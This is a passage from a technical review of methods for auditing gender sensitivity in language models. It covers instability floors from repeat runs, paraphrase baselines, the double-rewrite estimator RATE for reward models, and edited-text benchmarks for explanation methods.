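The terms 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q) are the rates at which two runs on the same text disagree, called the instability floor. Gender adds only the square of its effect to the average of these rates. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, repeated runs disagree 50 percent of the time on the father's version and 48 percent on the mother's, an average of 49 percent. The ten-point advantage for mothers adds only one point, so the expected flip rate between the versions is 50 percent. A researcher who measured the floor only on fathers' messages would also get 50 percent and see no excess.

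The floor, meaning how often decisions differ between runs on identical input, can be high. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a medical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases, changing nothing between runs, and compared every pair of runs for each case. The agent's decisions differed in 8.7 percent of comparisons. The rate was lowest for moving a patient to intensive care (2.2 percent) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9 percent). Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. Taking the majority answer from five runs lowered the main model's floor by 39 percent.

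They recommend testing direction separately by counting how many flips go each way. If gender has no effect on any message, a flip is equally likely to favor the mother or the father, however unstable the model is. This test needs only one run per version, but it can miss effects that favor mothers in some messages and fathers in others. It also can't distinguish the effect of gender from the effect of a one-sided editing error.

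### Repeat runs and separate swaps in EQUITRIAGE

A repeat-run control, which measures how often a model's answer changes when the input stays the same, can matter a great deal in an audit such as *EQUITRIAGE*, a study of emergency triage. *EQUITRIAGE* changed the patient's gender and first name in 9,346 cases and asked five models to assign one of five urgency levels. A program made these changes in a fixed template, so no editor model could alter the style. The flip rates, or shares of cases in which the assigned level changed, ranged from 9.9 to 43.8 percent, all above the 5 percent that the researchers had allowed for random variation.

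To measure that variation, they ran 500 unchanged cases twice through Gemini-3-Flash. Of the 499 usable pairs, 2 (0.4 percent) flipped. But they tested only this model, and through a different online service than in the main experiment.

The audit's "blind" condition provides a rough check on the other models. In this condition, the researchers removed the patient's name, age and gender and replaced gendered pronouns. The two versions of a case differed only in name and gender, so this step should have made them identical.

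| Tested model | Flips when name and gender differ | Flips in the blind condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

*EQUITRIAGE* presents all five flip rates in the middle column as evidence of sensitivity to gender. But DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron flipped about as often or more often on apparently identical texts, so random variation could account for most of their flips. The comparison isn't exact, because removing a patient's age may make a model less certain and therefore less consistent.

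DeepSeek's overall flip rate provides almost no evidence of sensitivity to the patient's gender, but the direction of its flips provides strong evidence. When name and gender differed, flips made the woman's version less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man's version (about 8.2 percent of all pairs versus 3.8 percent). In the blind condition, the ratio was 1.00.

For two models, the researchers also tested the two parts of the edit separately. One test changed "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male". The other changed only the name, for example from Keisha to Aaliyah, and kept the patient's gender and race the same. The ratio in the table is again the number of flips against the female version divided by the number against the male version. In the name-only test, the ratio therefore only compares how name swaps affected female and male patients.

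| What changed | Gemini: flips | Gemini: ratio | DeepSeek: flips | DeepSeek: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |

Changing a patient's name to another of the same gender flipped DeepSeek's output almost as often as changing the patient's gender, but only the gender changes worked mainly against women. The effect was stronger when the name changed along with the gender, perhaps because a female name makes the patient's gender more prominent, or because changing only the gender can produce odd combinations such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male".

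Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Changing both the name and the gender produced fewer flips than changing either one alone, and *EQUITRIAGE* suggests that the model's answers are more stable when the name matches the gender. But the difference may also come from the online service, because Gemini's separate swaps, unlike DeepSeek's, ran through a different service from its main experiment. A third test on that service, which removed the name and gender but kept the age, had a flip rate of 18.0 percent, nearly the same as the two swaps. Such similar rates from three quite different edits suggest that much of the increase came from the change of service.

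### Comparing edits with matched paraphrases

Repeat runs on the same text show how much a model's answers vary without an edit, but not how much they would vary after any small change in wording. Every edit for gender also changes other features of the text, so Yang and colleagues ask whether the edit changes the output more than a paraphrase with the same meaning does.

The paraphrase used for comparison has to change about as much of the text as the edit does. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase medical cases, changing 5 percent of the tokens (words or parts of words) flipped 6 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about whether a patient could manage at home, and changing 60 percent flipped 14 percent. A paraphrase that changes much more text than the edit would therefore make the edit's effect look too small, as when a one-word gender swap is compared with a complete rewrite.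 One that changes much less text would make the effect look too large.

They match the two as follows:

1. Count the token insertions, deletions and substitutions in the gender edit, and divide by the length of the original.
2. Ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens and keeps the meaning.
3. Measure the result, report it back to GPT-5.2 and try again, up to 50 times, until the share is within half a percentage point of the target.
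4. If no attempt comes close enough, use the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.

In one original text, a Reddit user who described herself as "28F" asked about pain in her arms when she sneezed. Changing her gender required changing one of the text's 58 tokens. The matched paraphrase also changed one token, turning "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache". In the medical cases, 196 of the 200 paraphrases for gender edits met the target.

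To measure how far the output moved, Yang and colleagues recommend the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log₂[P(k) / M(k)]

The sum covers every answer k. The divergence is 0 when the two versions have identical probabilities and 1 when they have no possible answer in common. If the probability of "urgent" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the divergence is about 0.021, although the decision doesn't flip.

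For each text, they calculate the divergence between the original and the gender edit, and subtract the divergence between the original and the paraphrase. A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. Pairing helps because any change has a large effect on some texts, which are close to the decision boundary, and hardly any effect on others.

The divergence has no sign, so a separate regression measures direction:

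Δᵢ = β·dᵢ + εᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the score of the gender edit minus the score of the paraphrase, dᵢ is +1 for a change to female and −1 for a change to male, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. If there are equal numbers of edits in each direction and paraphrasing shifts the scores of men's and women's texts by the same average amount, β estimates t + (a − b)/2. The regression therefore removes editing errors that are equal in both directions but keeps opposite ones.

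Yang and colleagues checked that the method could detect an obvious effect. They swapped a patient's gender and asked the model, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87 percent of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 96 percent for the 70B version, far above the paraphrase baseline. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect on the answer.

### What the comparisons found

Most of the apparent effects of gender in the medical studies were no larger than the effects of rewording. The medical tests all concern the patient's gender, but in some of the Reddit questions the patient is also the writer.

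Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA medical exam questions where it shouldn't affect the diagnosis. The model's answer flipped in 14.9 percent of cases, compared with 14.1 percent for paraphrases, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.27). They attribute these figures to DeepSeek-R1 in the main text, but according to the appendix the figures came from a much smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama was more sensitive to gender swaps than to paraphrasing, with flip rates of 7.4 and 6.0 percent (p = 0.038) and average divergences of 0.041 and 0.032 (p = 0.016). The larger model was more consistent overall, which may have made a small effect of gender easier to detect.

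**MedPerturb.** An earlier study had reported that language models were sensitive to gender and style when deciding how to treat patients. Yang and colleagues repeated it with 100 cases, three yes-or-no questions and two Llama models. They tested four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding "colorful" language such as exclamations and "really". They used five measures of change, which gave 120 tests in total. Five were significant after correction for the number of tests, all for colorful language with the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

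They also compared the edits with repeated runs on unchanged text. On two of the three questions, the larger model's output changed significantly more after a gender swap than between repeated runs, but not significantly more than after a paraphrase. Across all four edits, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded the repeat-run baseline, and only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The two comparisons use different statistical tests, so the paraphrases may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2.

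The Q-Pain dataset varies a patient's race and gender in decisions about pain treatment. Yang and colleagues compared eight groups of patients using GPT-2 Large, an early language model, and found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons. In four of the five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. This doesn't test whether the demographic effect exceeds the paraphrase effect, because both can be significant even when one is much larger. A direct regression on race with matched paraphrases found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients in GPT-2 or two newer models.

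The DiscrimEval benchmark has 70 scenarios, each requiring a yes-or-no decision about a person of a given age, race and gender. Yang and colleagues compared a 60-year-old white man with 14 profiles that each differed from his in one attribute. None of the 14 contrasts significantly exceeded the paraphrase baseline in either Llama model, although the raw effects were large. In the 70B model, describing the person as Black raised the average log-odds of "yes" by 1.00, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

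**Bias in Bios.** The clear exception was that the log-odds of "professor" fell by about half a unit when an edit changed the subject of a biography to a woman. The odds fell by about 38 percent for Qwen3-32B and slightly more for Qwen3-8B. The direction was clear in 4,472 biographies and again in a separate set of 1,724. In the smaller set, Qwen3-8B's flip rate was no longer significantly above the paraphrase baseline (p = 0.093), but the shift in log-odds was still −0.551.

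### Why a result below the baseline doesn't rule out bias

A test against paraphrases determines whether a gender edit moves the output more than rewording does. The test can miss a real effect of gender. Suppose the school's model scores every mother 0.02 lower than an otherwise identical father, while a harmless paraphrase raises half of the scores by 0.05 and lowers the other half by 0.05. The paired test finds no excess for gender because paraphrasing moves each score further, even though the paraphrase effects average out to zero and every mother is at a disadvantage.

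This possibility matters for DiscrimEval, where the raw effects are signed averages but the five measures used in the comparison with paraphrases ignore whether the answer moved toward "yes" or "no". Yang and colleagues didn't use the directional regression because each contrast changes the same reference profile in only one direction. Their result shows that the answers moved no more than they would after rewording, but not that the average shift toward "yes" was random. One could test whether the shift was random by comparing the signed shifts for each profile with those for its paraphrases across the 70 scenarios.

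Small samples also make effects harder to detect. MedPerturb has only 100 cases, and on one question Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes" to 99 of the originals, so an edit would need a very large effect to change the flip rate much. The divergence still captures smaller changes in probability, and in simulations it detected moderate effects that the flip rate usually missed.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even a slight paraphrase can alter the emphasis of a medical case, which raises the baseline and makes a real effect harder to find. In their example of a long paraphrase, the woman with the aching arms originally asked whether she should be worried. The paraphrase, intended to match the colorful edit, has her ask whether to "consider this urgent" and adds that the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab". A doctor could reasonably answer this version differently. The risk is smaller for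 gender edits because their paraphrases often change only a word or two, though even one word can matter in a medical question.

The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. Yang and colleagues tested a second baseline, which added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" instead of paraphrasing. Colorful language had significant effects on both Llama models relative to this baseline, but only on the smaller one relative to paraphrases. The added sentence changes much less text than the colorful edit, so its effect is easier to exceed. The effects of the gender edits didn't exceed either baseline.

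### How a stereotyped edit can exceed the baseline

Making messages more colorful, without changing anyone's gender, raised Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate on whether the patient could manage at home by 17 points more than paraphrasing did. This matters for studies of writer gender. If an editor model makes messages more expressive whenever it rewrites them as a woman's, the tested model may react to the expressive language, and the researcher would record a significant effect of gender.

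Matching the number of changed tokens doesn't prevent this. The stereotyped edit of the father's bus message, which added "and i was worried sick", made six word changes in a 17-word message. A matched paraphrase would make about as many changes but wouldn't add the worry. Suppose such paraphrases move the school's urgency score by 0.03 on average. To separate the effect of the signature from that of the worry, the researcher can write all four combinations and might get these scores:

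| Signature | Without the worry | With the worry |
|---|---|---|
| "Leos dad" | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "Leos mom" | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The stereotyped edit raises the score from 0.40 to 0.51, well above the paraphrase baseline. Only 0.01 of this increase comes from the signature, and a father who said he was worried sick would receive the other 0.10 too. If the editor removed similar worries when turning mothers into fathers, the errors would be +0.10 and −0.10, and the directional regression would also estimate the effect of gender as 0.11 instead of 0.01.

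If the message with both "mom" and the worry had instead scored 0.60, the school's model would be reacting more strongly to a worried mother than to a worried father. This would be real sensitivity to gender, and an experiment that changed only the signature on calm messages would miss it.

Writing all four combinations is practical when the researcher knows that the editor added one worry. If the editor also changed the tone, punctuation and sentence order, writing every combination would take 32 versions of each message.

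## Rewriting twice to cancel unintended changes

When an editor model makes many changes to a text, writing every combination of them is impractical. A researcher can instead try to give both texts in a pair the same unintended changes, without identifying them. For example, an editor might correct the spelling in a father's message while turning it into a mother's. The researcher then has the editor turn the mother's version back into a father's and compares the two rewritten messages, which both have correct spelling.

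Reber, Richardson and colleagues (ICML 2025) turned this idea into a method called the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE). They designed it for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training so that the language model learns to give answers people prefer. But RATE works with any model that takes a text as input and returns a number, including the school's urgency model.

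### Single and double rewrites

Let W be 1 if a text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. R(y) is the tested model's score for text y, and Re(y, w) is the editor's rewrite of y with the attribute set to w. An ordinary comparison uses a single rewrite:

if the original has W = 1: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

if the original has W = 0: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)

RATE replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite:

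if the original has W = 1: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

if the original has W = 0: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Every line subtracts the score without the attribute from the score with it. Reber and colleagues show the difference with an attribute that shouldn't matter to a reward model, namely whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes to a review and had GPT-4o change whether it started with a vowel.

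| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | Yes | −5.6 |

The single rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the review's score by two points. The double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The two-point difference arose because GPT-4o had corrected the spelling without being asked, which raised the reward model's score.

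Rewriting twice can also cancel a change in content. In another review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to make the text start with a vowel, then to "My ex-girlfriend" to make it start with a consonant again. The second rewrite kept "ex-", so both texts in the pair contain the same mistake.

The full procedure is:

1. Label each original text as having the attribute or not.
2. Have the editor rewrite it with the opposite value and change nothing else.
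3. Have the editor rewrite the result with the original value.
4. Score both rewrites and subtract as above.
5. Average the differences separately for originals with the attribute and originals without it.
6. Combine the two averages, weighting each by its number of texts.

The averages in step 5 can differ for good reasons. For example, changing the writer's gender may have a larger effect on the kinds of messages mothers send than on the kinds fathers send.

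Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice with GPT-4o, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rewrite. They had to refine their instructions because GPT-4o often answered texts phrased as questions instead of rewriting them. This could easily happen with messages from parents too.

### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the correct effect on average under two assumptions. They divide a text into the attribute W, features Z that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and features ξ that it may change (such as spelling).

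**The errors don't depend on the direction of the edit.** After a rewrite, the features ξ must follow the same distribution whether the editor added the attribute or removed it. The editor needn't make identical changes in every text. If it corrects the spelling in nine out of ten texts in either direction, some pairs will have a correction in only one of their two texts, but these differences average out in a large sample.

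**The effects add up.** The score must be the sum of one part that depends on W and Z and another that depends on ξ:

R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ)

Correct spelling, for example, must be worth the same number of points to a mother as to a father.

The proof is short. Take an original with W = 1, and let ξ′ and ξ″ be the changeable features after the first and second rewrites. The difference between the two scores is:

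[R₁(1, Z) + R₂(ξ″)] − [R₁(0, Z) + R₂(ξ′)]

Since ξ′ and ξ″ follow the same distribution, R₂(ξ′) and R₂(ξ″) have the same average and cancel, leaving R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z), the effect of the attribute alone. Because they cancel only on average, RATE doesn't correct an absolute change or a flip rate, and the result for any one pair may still be wrong.

If the attribute's effect depends on other features that the editor changes, the double rewrite measures the effect in the editor's prose, which may differ from the effect in the original texts. Suppose the school's model gives mothers lower scores only when their messages contain spelling mistakes. The editor corrects the mistakes in both rewrites, so RATE's estimate of the effect of gender is zero, although mothers who misspell words are at a disadvantage.

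Reber and colleagues describe the assumptions as sufficient conditions, meant to show that imperfect rewrites can yield a correct estimate. A particular editor may or may not satisfy them.

### Experiments with RATE

Reber and colleagues tested the method on many reviews by adding typos only to those that started with a vowel and varying the share of misspelled words. The true effect of starting with a vowel should be close to zero throughout. As the typos increased, the single-rewrite estimate and a simple comparison of unedited reviews both became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

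This is strong evidence that RATE removes the effect of spelling corrections, but the test favored the method. GPT-4o corrects nearly all typos whichever way it edits, and its other changes are unlikely to depend on which way it changes a review's first letter. They are much more likely to depend on the direction of the edit when it changes the writer's gender.

A second experiment measured the effect of length on a classifier that judges whether a review is positive. It used sets of about 9,000 reviews, selected to range from a balanced set to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. As the imbalance grew, the simple comparison of long and short reviews increasingly mixed the effect of sentiment into its estimate for length. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward as the imbalance grew, while the double-rewrite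 estimate didn't.

A single rewrite did almost as well as a double rewrite in a third experiment, on whether a reward model favors helpful responses. The true effect was unknown, so the experiment tested whether the estimate stayed constant when helpful responses in the sample became more or less complex. Both methods gave roughly constant estimates, though the double rewrite was somewhat steadier.

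Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to leading reward models. The simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The researchers suggest that reward models' supposed preference for long answers may mainly be an artifact of comparing unedited texts. One model, from the company NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for length. According to RATE, it reduced that preference less than the simple comparison suggests, and may have started to penalize complexity. The true effects for these models are unknown, so the results show that the choice of method matters, but not that RATE's figures are right.

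In one example, a response asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". When told to make the response more positive, GPT-4o replaced the question with an explanation of the service of that name, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The second, more negative rewrite kept the explanation and scored 0.094. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of 0.031 for positive sentiment, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.014.

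### One rewrite in each direction

Some later research on reward models uses single rewrites. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains on them and accepts that they are imperfect approximations. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, describe RATE's correction but use a different check. To test whether a reward model favors some behavior, such as giving step-by-step instructions, they add it to a low-scoring response and remove it from a high-scoring one. They accept the explanation only if the addition raises the reward and the removal lowers it.

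This check catches some errors that are the same in both directions. If the editor also corrects spelling, and this raises the urgency score by more than being a mother does, rewriting a mother's message as a father's raises the score instead of lowering it, and the explanation fails the check. The check would reject a real but small effect of gender, whereas RATE would estimate its size. The check can also pass a false effect, if the editor adds worry when rewriting a message as a mother's and removes it when rewriting one as a father's.

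### Double rewriting for writer gender

Stereotypes violate RATE's assumption that errors don't depend on the direction of the edit. Suppose being a mother truly raises the score by t = 0.02, and every first rewrite corrects the spelling, which adds 0.05 to the score. When the editor writes as a mother, it also adds "i was worried sick", which raises the score by s = 0.03. When it writes as a father, it adds no stereotype and removes any mention of worry. The table shows what happens to a father's message and a similar one from a mother, neither of which originally mentions worry.

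| | Father's message | Mother's message |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| First rewrite | 0.50 (as a mother) | 0.45 (as a father) |
| Second rewrite | 0.45 (as a father) | 0.50 (as a mother) |
| Single-rewrite estimate | 0.50 − 0.40 = +0.10 | 0.42 − 0.45 = −0.03 |
| Double-rewrite estimate | 0.50 − 0.45 = +0.05 | 0.50 − 0.45 = +0.05 |

The double rewrite removes the effect of the spelling correction but not the effect of the worry, so the estimate is t + s = 0.05 instead of 0.02. Agreement between the two columns doesn't show that the estimate is correct, because both contain the same error.

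The average of the two single-rewrite estimates is 0.035, which is closer to the truth. Only the father's single-rewrite pair contains an added worry, so averaging halves the worry's effect. Both double-rewrite pairs contain one, so double rewriting can make a stereotype's effect look larger. Double rewriting is more accurate when the originals differ in ways that the editor removes. If only fathers misspelled words and the editor added no stereotypes, the average of the single-rewrite estimates would be 0.045, but RATE would give the correct 0.02.

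The result also depends on whether the editor keeps its own additions in the second rewrite. Suppose it keeps the worry when it turns the mother's version back into a father's, as GPT-4o kept the ex-girlfriend. The last score in the father's column is then 0.48, and his pair gives the correct 0.02. The mother's pair still gives 0.05, because the editor adds the worry only in the second rewrite. A gap between fathers' and mothers' messages in step 5 may therefore indicate a stereotype, although gender may also matter more in one group's messages.

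Reber and colleagues found similar additions when they edited sentiment. One response was a neutral question about whether a user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares. After a positive rewrite and then a negative one, the clothes were "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues attribute this to sentiment being poorly defined for the text, since a neutral question has no sentiment to reverse. Many messages to a school likewise give no sign of the writer's gender, so an editor told to change it has to add something.

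*VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language-model judges, also uses rewritten pairs, but it requires the unintended changes to have a small effect compared with the intended one, rather than relying on errors to cancel. In the school example, the stereotype has a larger effect than gender, so those edits would be unsuitable for this method.

### Rewriting the same message as a woman and as a man

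A researcher can also have the editor rewrite one message twice, once as a mother's and once as a father's, and compare the results:

R(Re(y, woman)) − R(Re(y, man))

Both versions come directly from the same original, so the researcher needn't know who wrote it. Corrections that the editor makes in both versions cancel out. But for the father's message in the table, the difference is again 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05, because only the mother's version contains the worry. The editor may also change one version more than the other, since rewriting a father's message as a mother's requires more changes than rewriting it as a father's.

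Van Koevering and Field (2026) used this design to study writing style in *It's How You Ask*. They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, once in language that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?", and once in more direct language associated with men. Several models gave plainer answers to the feminine versions, especially for emails and job applications. GPT-4's emails, for example, scored 60.2 for formality in response to the feminine versions and 63.1 in response to the masculine ones. Telling the model to sign the document with a female or male name had no significant effect.

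Van Koevering and Field wanted to know how models respond to this kind of language, whoever uses it, so the hedges and questions were part of what they meant to test. But only the instructions for the women's versions called for polite forms and more pronouns such as "she" and "her", and only those for the men's versions called for more numbers. One original request was about a cover letter for a sailing instructor of unstated gender. The women's version asks for help "bringing out her passion for the water", which makes the instructor a woman, while the men's version leaves the gender open. In another request, a student's complaint about getting no credit for homework became a "slight issue" in the women's version only. A model could reasonably answer the two versions of either request differently without reacting to the writer's style.

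*Style over Substance?* (2026) used paired rewrites to test AI reviewers of scientific papers. With the default prompt, the reviewer preferred the version in native-sounding English in 17 percent of comparisons and the non-native version in 21 percent, a difference that chance could explain. When the versions differed in how confident they sounded, it preferred the confident one in 36 percent and the other in 4 percent. If a language model editing the writer's gender also makes women sound less confident, a study could easily mistake a reaction to confidence for a reaction to gender.

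Using several language models as editors helps only if they make different mistakes. If they all associate mothers with worry, their edits would produce the same wrong result. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) define a pair as two opposite rewrites of one response, though to save money they often use the original as the version without the attribute. They repeat the edits with models from three companies and look for effects that appear with all of them. This makes one model's tendencies less likely to explain a result, but they say they can't guarantee that they have separated an attribute from every other change.

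### Evidence from outside the pair

Comparing the two rewrites can't expose a stereotype that appears in only one direction, so a researcher needs evidence that the editor didn't produce, such as human judgments. Van Koevering and Field had three people rate how realistic each request seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The men's versions averaged 4.33, almost the same as real requests (4.37), but the women's versions averaged only 3.35. The raters didn't agree closely, and they judged realism, not whether a woman might have written the text. Still, the gap suggests that GPT-4 exaggerated the women's style more than the men's.

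Real writing by women and men can also serve as a human reference, as it does in the audit of added words. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Llama 3.3 used "wonderful" 12 times in the female condition and 3 times in the male one. Without a human reference, such as the original speeches that Sourati and colleagues had, these counts can't show whether the model exaggerates the difference.

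As a further check, the researcher can compare the second rewrite with the original. The writer's gender is the same in both, so a difference in score can't be an effect of gender. Reber and colleagues made this comparison for sentiment and found that the rewards had shifted, which showed that GPT-4o had changed something besides sentiment. For writer gender, it helps to make the comparison separately for fathers and mothers. In the table, the father's score rises from 0.40 to 0.45 and the mother's from 0.42 to 0.50. The mother's score rises by 0.03 more because of the added worry.

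This check can fail when the two groups' original messages differ. If fathers made more spelling mistakes, so that correction raised their scores by 0.08 instead of 0.05, both groups would show the same rise and the researcher would not notice the added worry. Real mothers may also express worry more often than fathers, in which case some of what the editor adds is accurate, and the researcher would have to read the messages to find out how much.

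## Explanation benchmarks built from edited texts

Researchers also use edited pairs to grade explanation methods, which estimate how much a concept such as the writer's gender influences a model's output. The pairs serve as the answer key, so an edit that adds worry to a mother's message can distort these grades as well as the measured sensitivity of one model. Such errors can rank a worse method above a better one.

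### How to score an explanation

To grade a method, a researcher runs the tested model on both texts of a reference pair and subtracts one output from the other. The difference is the reference effect, which the method has to estimate without seeing the second text. Abraham and colleagues defined the error distance as the average distance between the reference effect and the estimate.

When the tested model chooses among several answers, the reference effect r and the estimate m are lists with one number per answer. Abraham and colleagues compared the lists in three ways:

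- L2 distance, ‖r − m‖, measures how far apart they are overall.
- Cosine distance, 1 − (r · m) / (‖r‖ ‖m‖), compares only their directions. It is 0 for the same direction, 1 for unrelated directions and 2 for opposite ones.
- Norm difference, | ‖r‖ − ‖m‖ |, compares only their sizes.

Later studies report the mean of the three, so a perfect method scores 0.

In the school's bus messages, changing the signature from "dad" to "mom" raised the probability of "urgent" by 0.01, but an edit that also added "i was worried sick" raised it by 0.11. Suppose one explanation method estimates the effect of gender as 0.01 and another as 0.11. The table shows the error of each method.

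| Method's estimate | Error if the reference changes only the signature | Error if the reference also adds the worry |
|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 0 | 0.094 |
| +0.11 | 0.094 | 0 |

The faulty reference reverses the ranking, and nothing in the scores warns the researcher.

Many explanation methods give importance scores on an arbitrary scale, which makes an error distance meaningless. For these, Gat and colleagues proposed order-faithfulness. A method S is order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal concept effect:

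S(C₁) > S(C₂) ⟺ CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂)

Toker and colleagues turned this condition into a score between 0 and 1. For each text, they take two concept changes and subtract the reference effect of one from that of the other, then do the same with the estimated effects. Each subtraction gives a list of numbers, and the score is the share of positions at which the two lists have the same sign. Guessing would give about 0.5.

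Errors that shift every concept's measured effect equally don't affect order-faithfulness, but an error tied to one concept can. If every edit also corrects the spelling, and this adds 0.05 to each effect, the order of the effects stays the same. Suppose instead that the writer's job has a true effect of 0.05 and gender has one of 0.01. If the gender edit also adds worry to the text, and this raises gender's measured effect above the job's, a method that ranks the two correctly loses points.

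### Restaurant reviews edited by people

For *CEBaB*, the first large benchmark of this kind, crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to make the description of the food, service, ambiance or noise positive or negative, or to remove it. For example, they might change "rude waiter" to "friendly waiter" in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The originals and edits total 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one from one to five stars.

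In 2022, most of the explanation methods that Abraham and colleagues tested couldn't beat a simple baseline called matching, which edits no text. To estimate the effect of better service, matching finds another real review with good service and the same opinions on everything else, then compares the tested model's outputs for the two reviews. The school could likewise compare the father's message with a real mother's message about a late bus. This avoids stereotypes that an editor model might add, but the two messages can differ in anything the matching leaves out.

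A year later, Gat and colleagues compared matching with edits by language models. The table below shows each method's error, averaged over five sentiment classifiers and 24 concept changes. In the last column, the estimates are averaged over ten edits or matches per review.

| Method | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
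| Edits by ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Edits by ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted opinions | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the right value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Editing clearly outperformed the other approaches. T5, a much smaller model than ChatGPT, ranked first after training on pairs of original reviews and human edits. Such training teaches a model both to edit well and to edit as these crowdworkers did, and both raise its score on the benchmark.

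The best matching method also depended on an editor model. Gat and colleagues used ChatGPT's edits to train an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. They trained it to give a review numbers close to those of versions in which only the intended concept had changed, and far from those of versions with the wrong change. Matching with this encoder was up to 1,000 times faster than generating an edit, but the pool of available reviews limited its accuracy. When the researchers added the human edits to the pool, the error fell to 0.09.

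They also proved that a method using approximate counterfactuals is always order-faithful if the approximate texts give, on average, the same output as the true intervention. A method that uses only observed data will sometimes get the order wrong, because a hidden confounder can reverse the true order without changing that data. An editor that adds worry to mothers' messages breaks the condition on the approximate texts. The theorem therefore shows what accurate edits would achieve, but not whether a particular model's edits are accurate.

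### When a language model writes the answer key

Human edits are expensive, so Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 write the reference pairs for a second benchmark, which uses tweets edited to suggest a writer's age, gender or job. They used it to test ChatGPT's edits, which had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method and 0.66 for a random match. They concluded that the new benchmark confirmed their earlier results, though they noted that a model had also generated the reference texts.

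That caveat matters a great deal. Let t be the true effect of the writer's gender on a classifier's score, a the effect of GPT-4's off-target changes, and a′ the effect of ChatGPT's. The reference effect is t + a and the estimate is t + a′, so the error is

|(t + a′) − (t + a)| = |a′ − a|

The true effect cancels out. ChatGPT gets a perfect score whenever its off-target changes have the same effect as GPT-4's, however large that effect is. Both models come from OpenAI, and they may well share an idea of how a teenage girl tweets. A matched tweet by a real writer doesn't contain GPT-4's stereotypes, so the benchmark would count their absence as an error. (In this dataset, GPT-4 had also rewritten most of the tweets in the matching pool, which reduces that disadvantage.)

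Gat and colleagues also put matching at a disadvantage by allowing only matches on a different subject, to test how the methods cope with unfamiliar topics. A tweet about climate change might therefore serve as the match for one about abortion.

ChatGPT's advantage is also less impressive when the distances are considered separately. For the classifier trained on GPT-4's labels, ChatGPT's edits had a cosine distance of 0.74, not much better than the best matching method's 0.84 and not far from 1, the distance for an unrelated direction. The large difference was in size, with a norm difference of 0.16 for ChatGPT's edits and 0.36 for the matching method. Light edits usually change a classifier's output only a little, so if the reference edits are also light, the sizes will agree even when the directions don't.

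Human edits of even a few hundred tweets would help to separate accuracy from habits the two models share. If ChatGPT's advantage were smaller when measured against the human edits, the models' shared errors would probably explain part of the original advantage.

### Structural counterfactuals in LIBERTy

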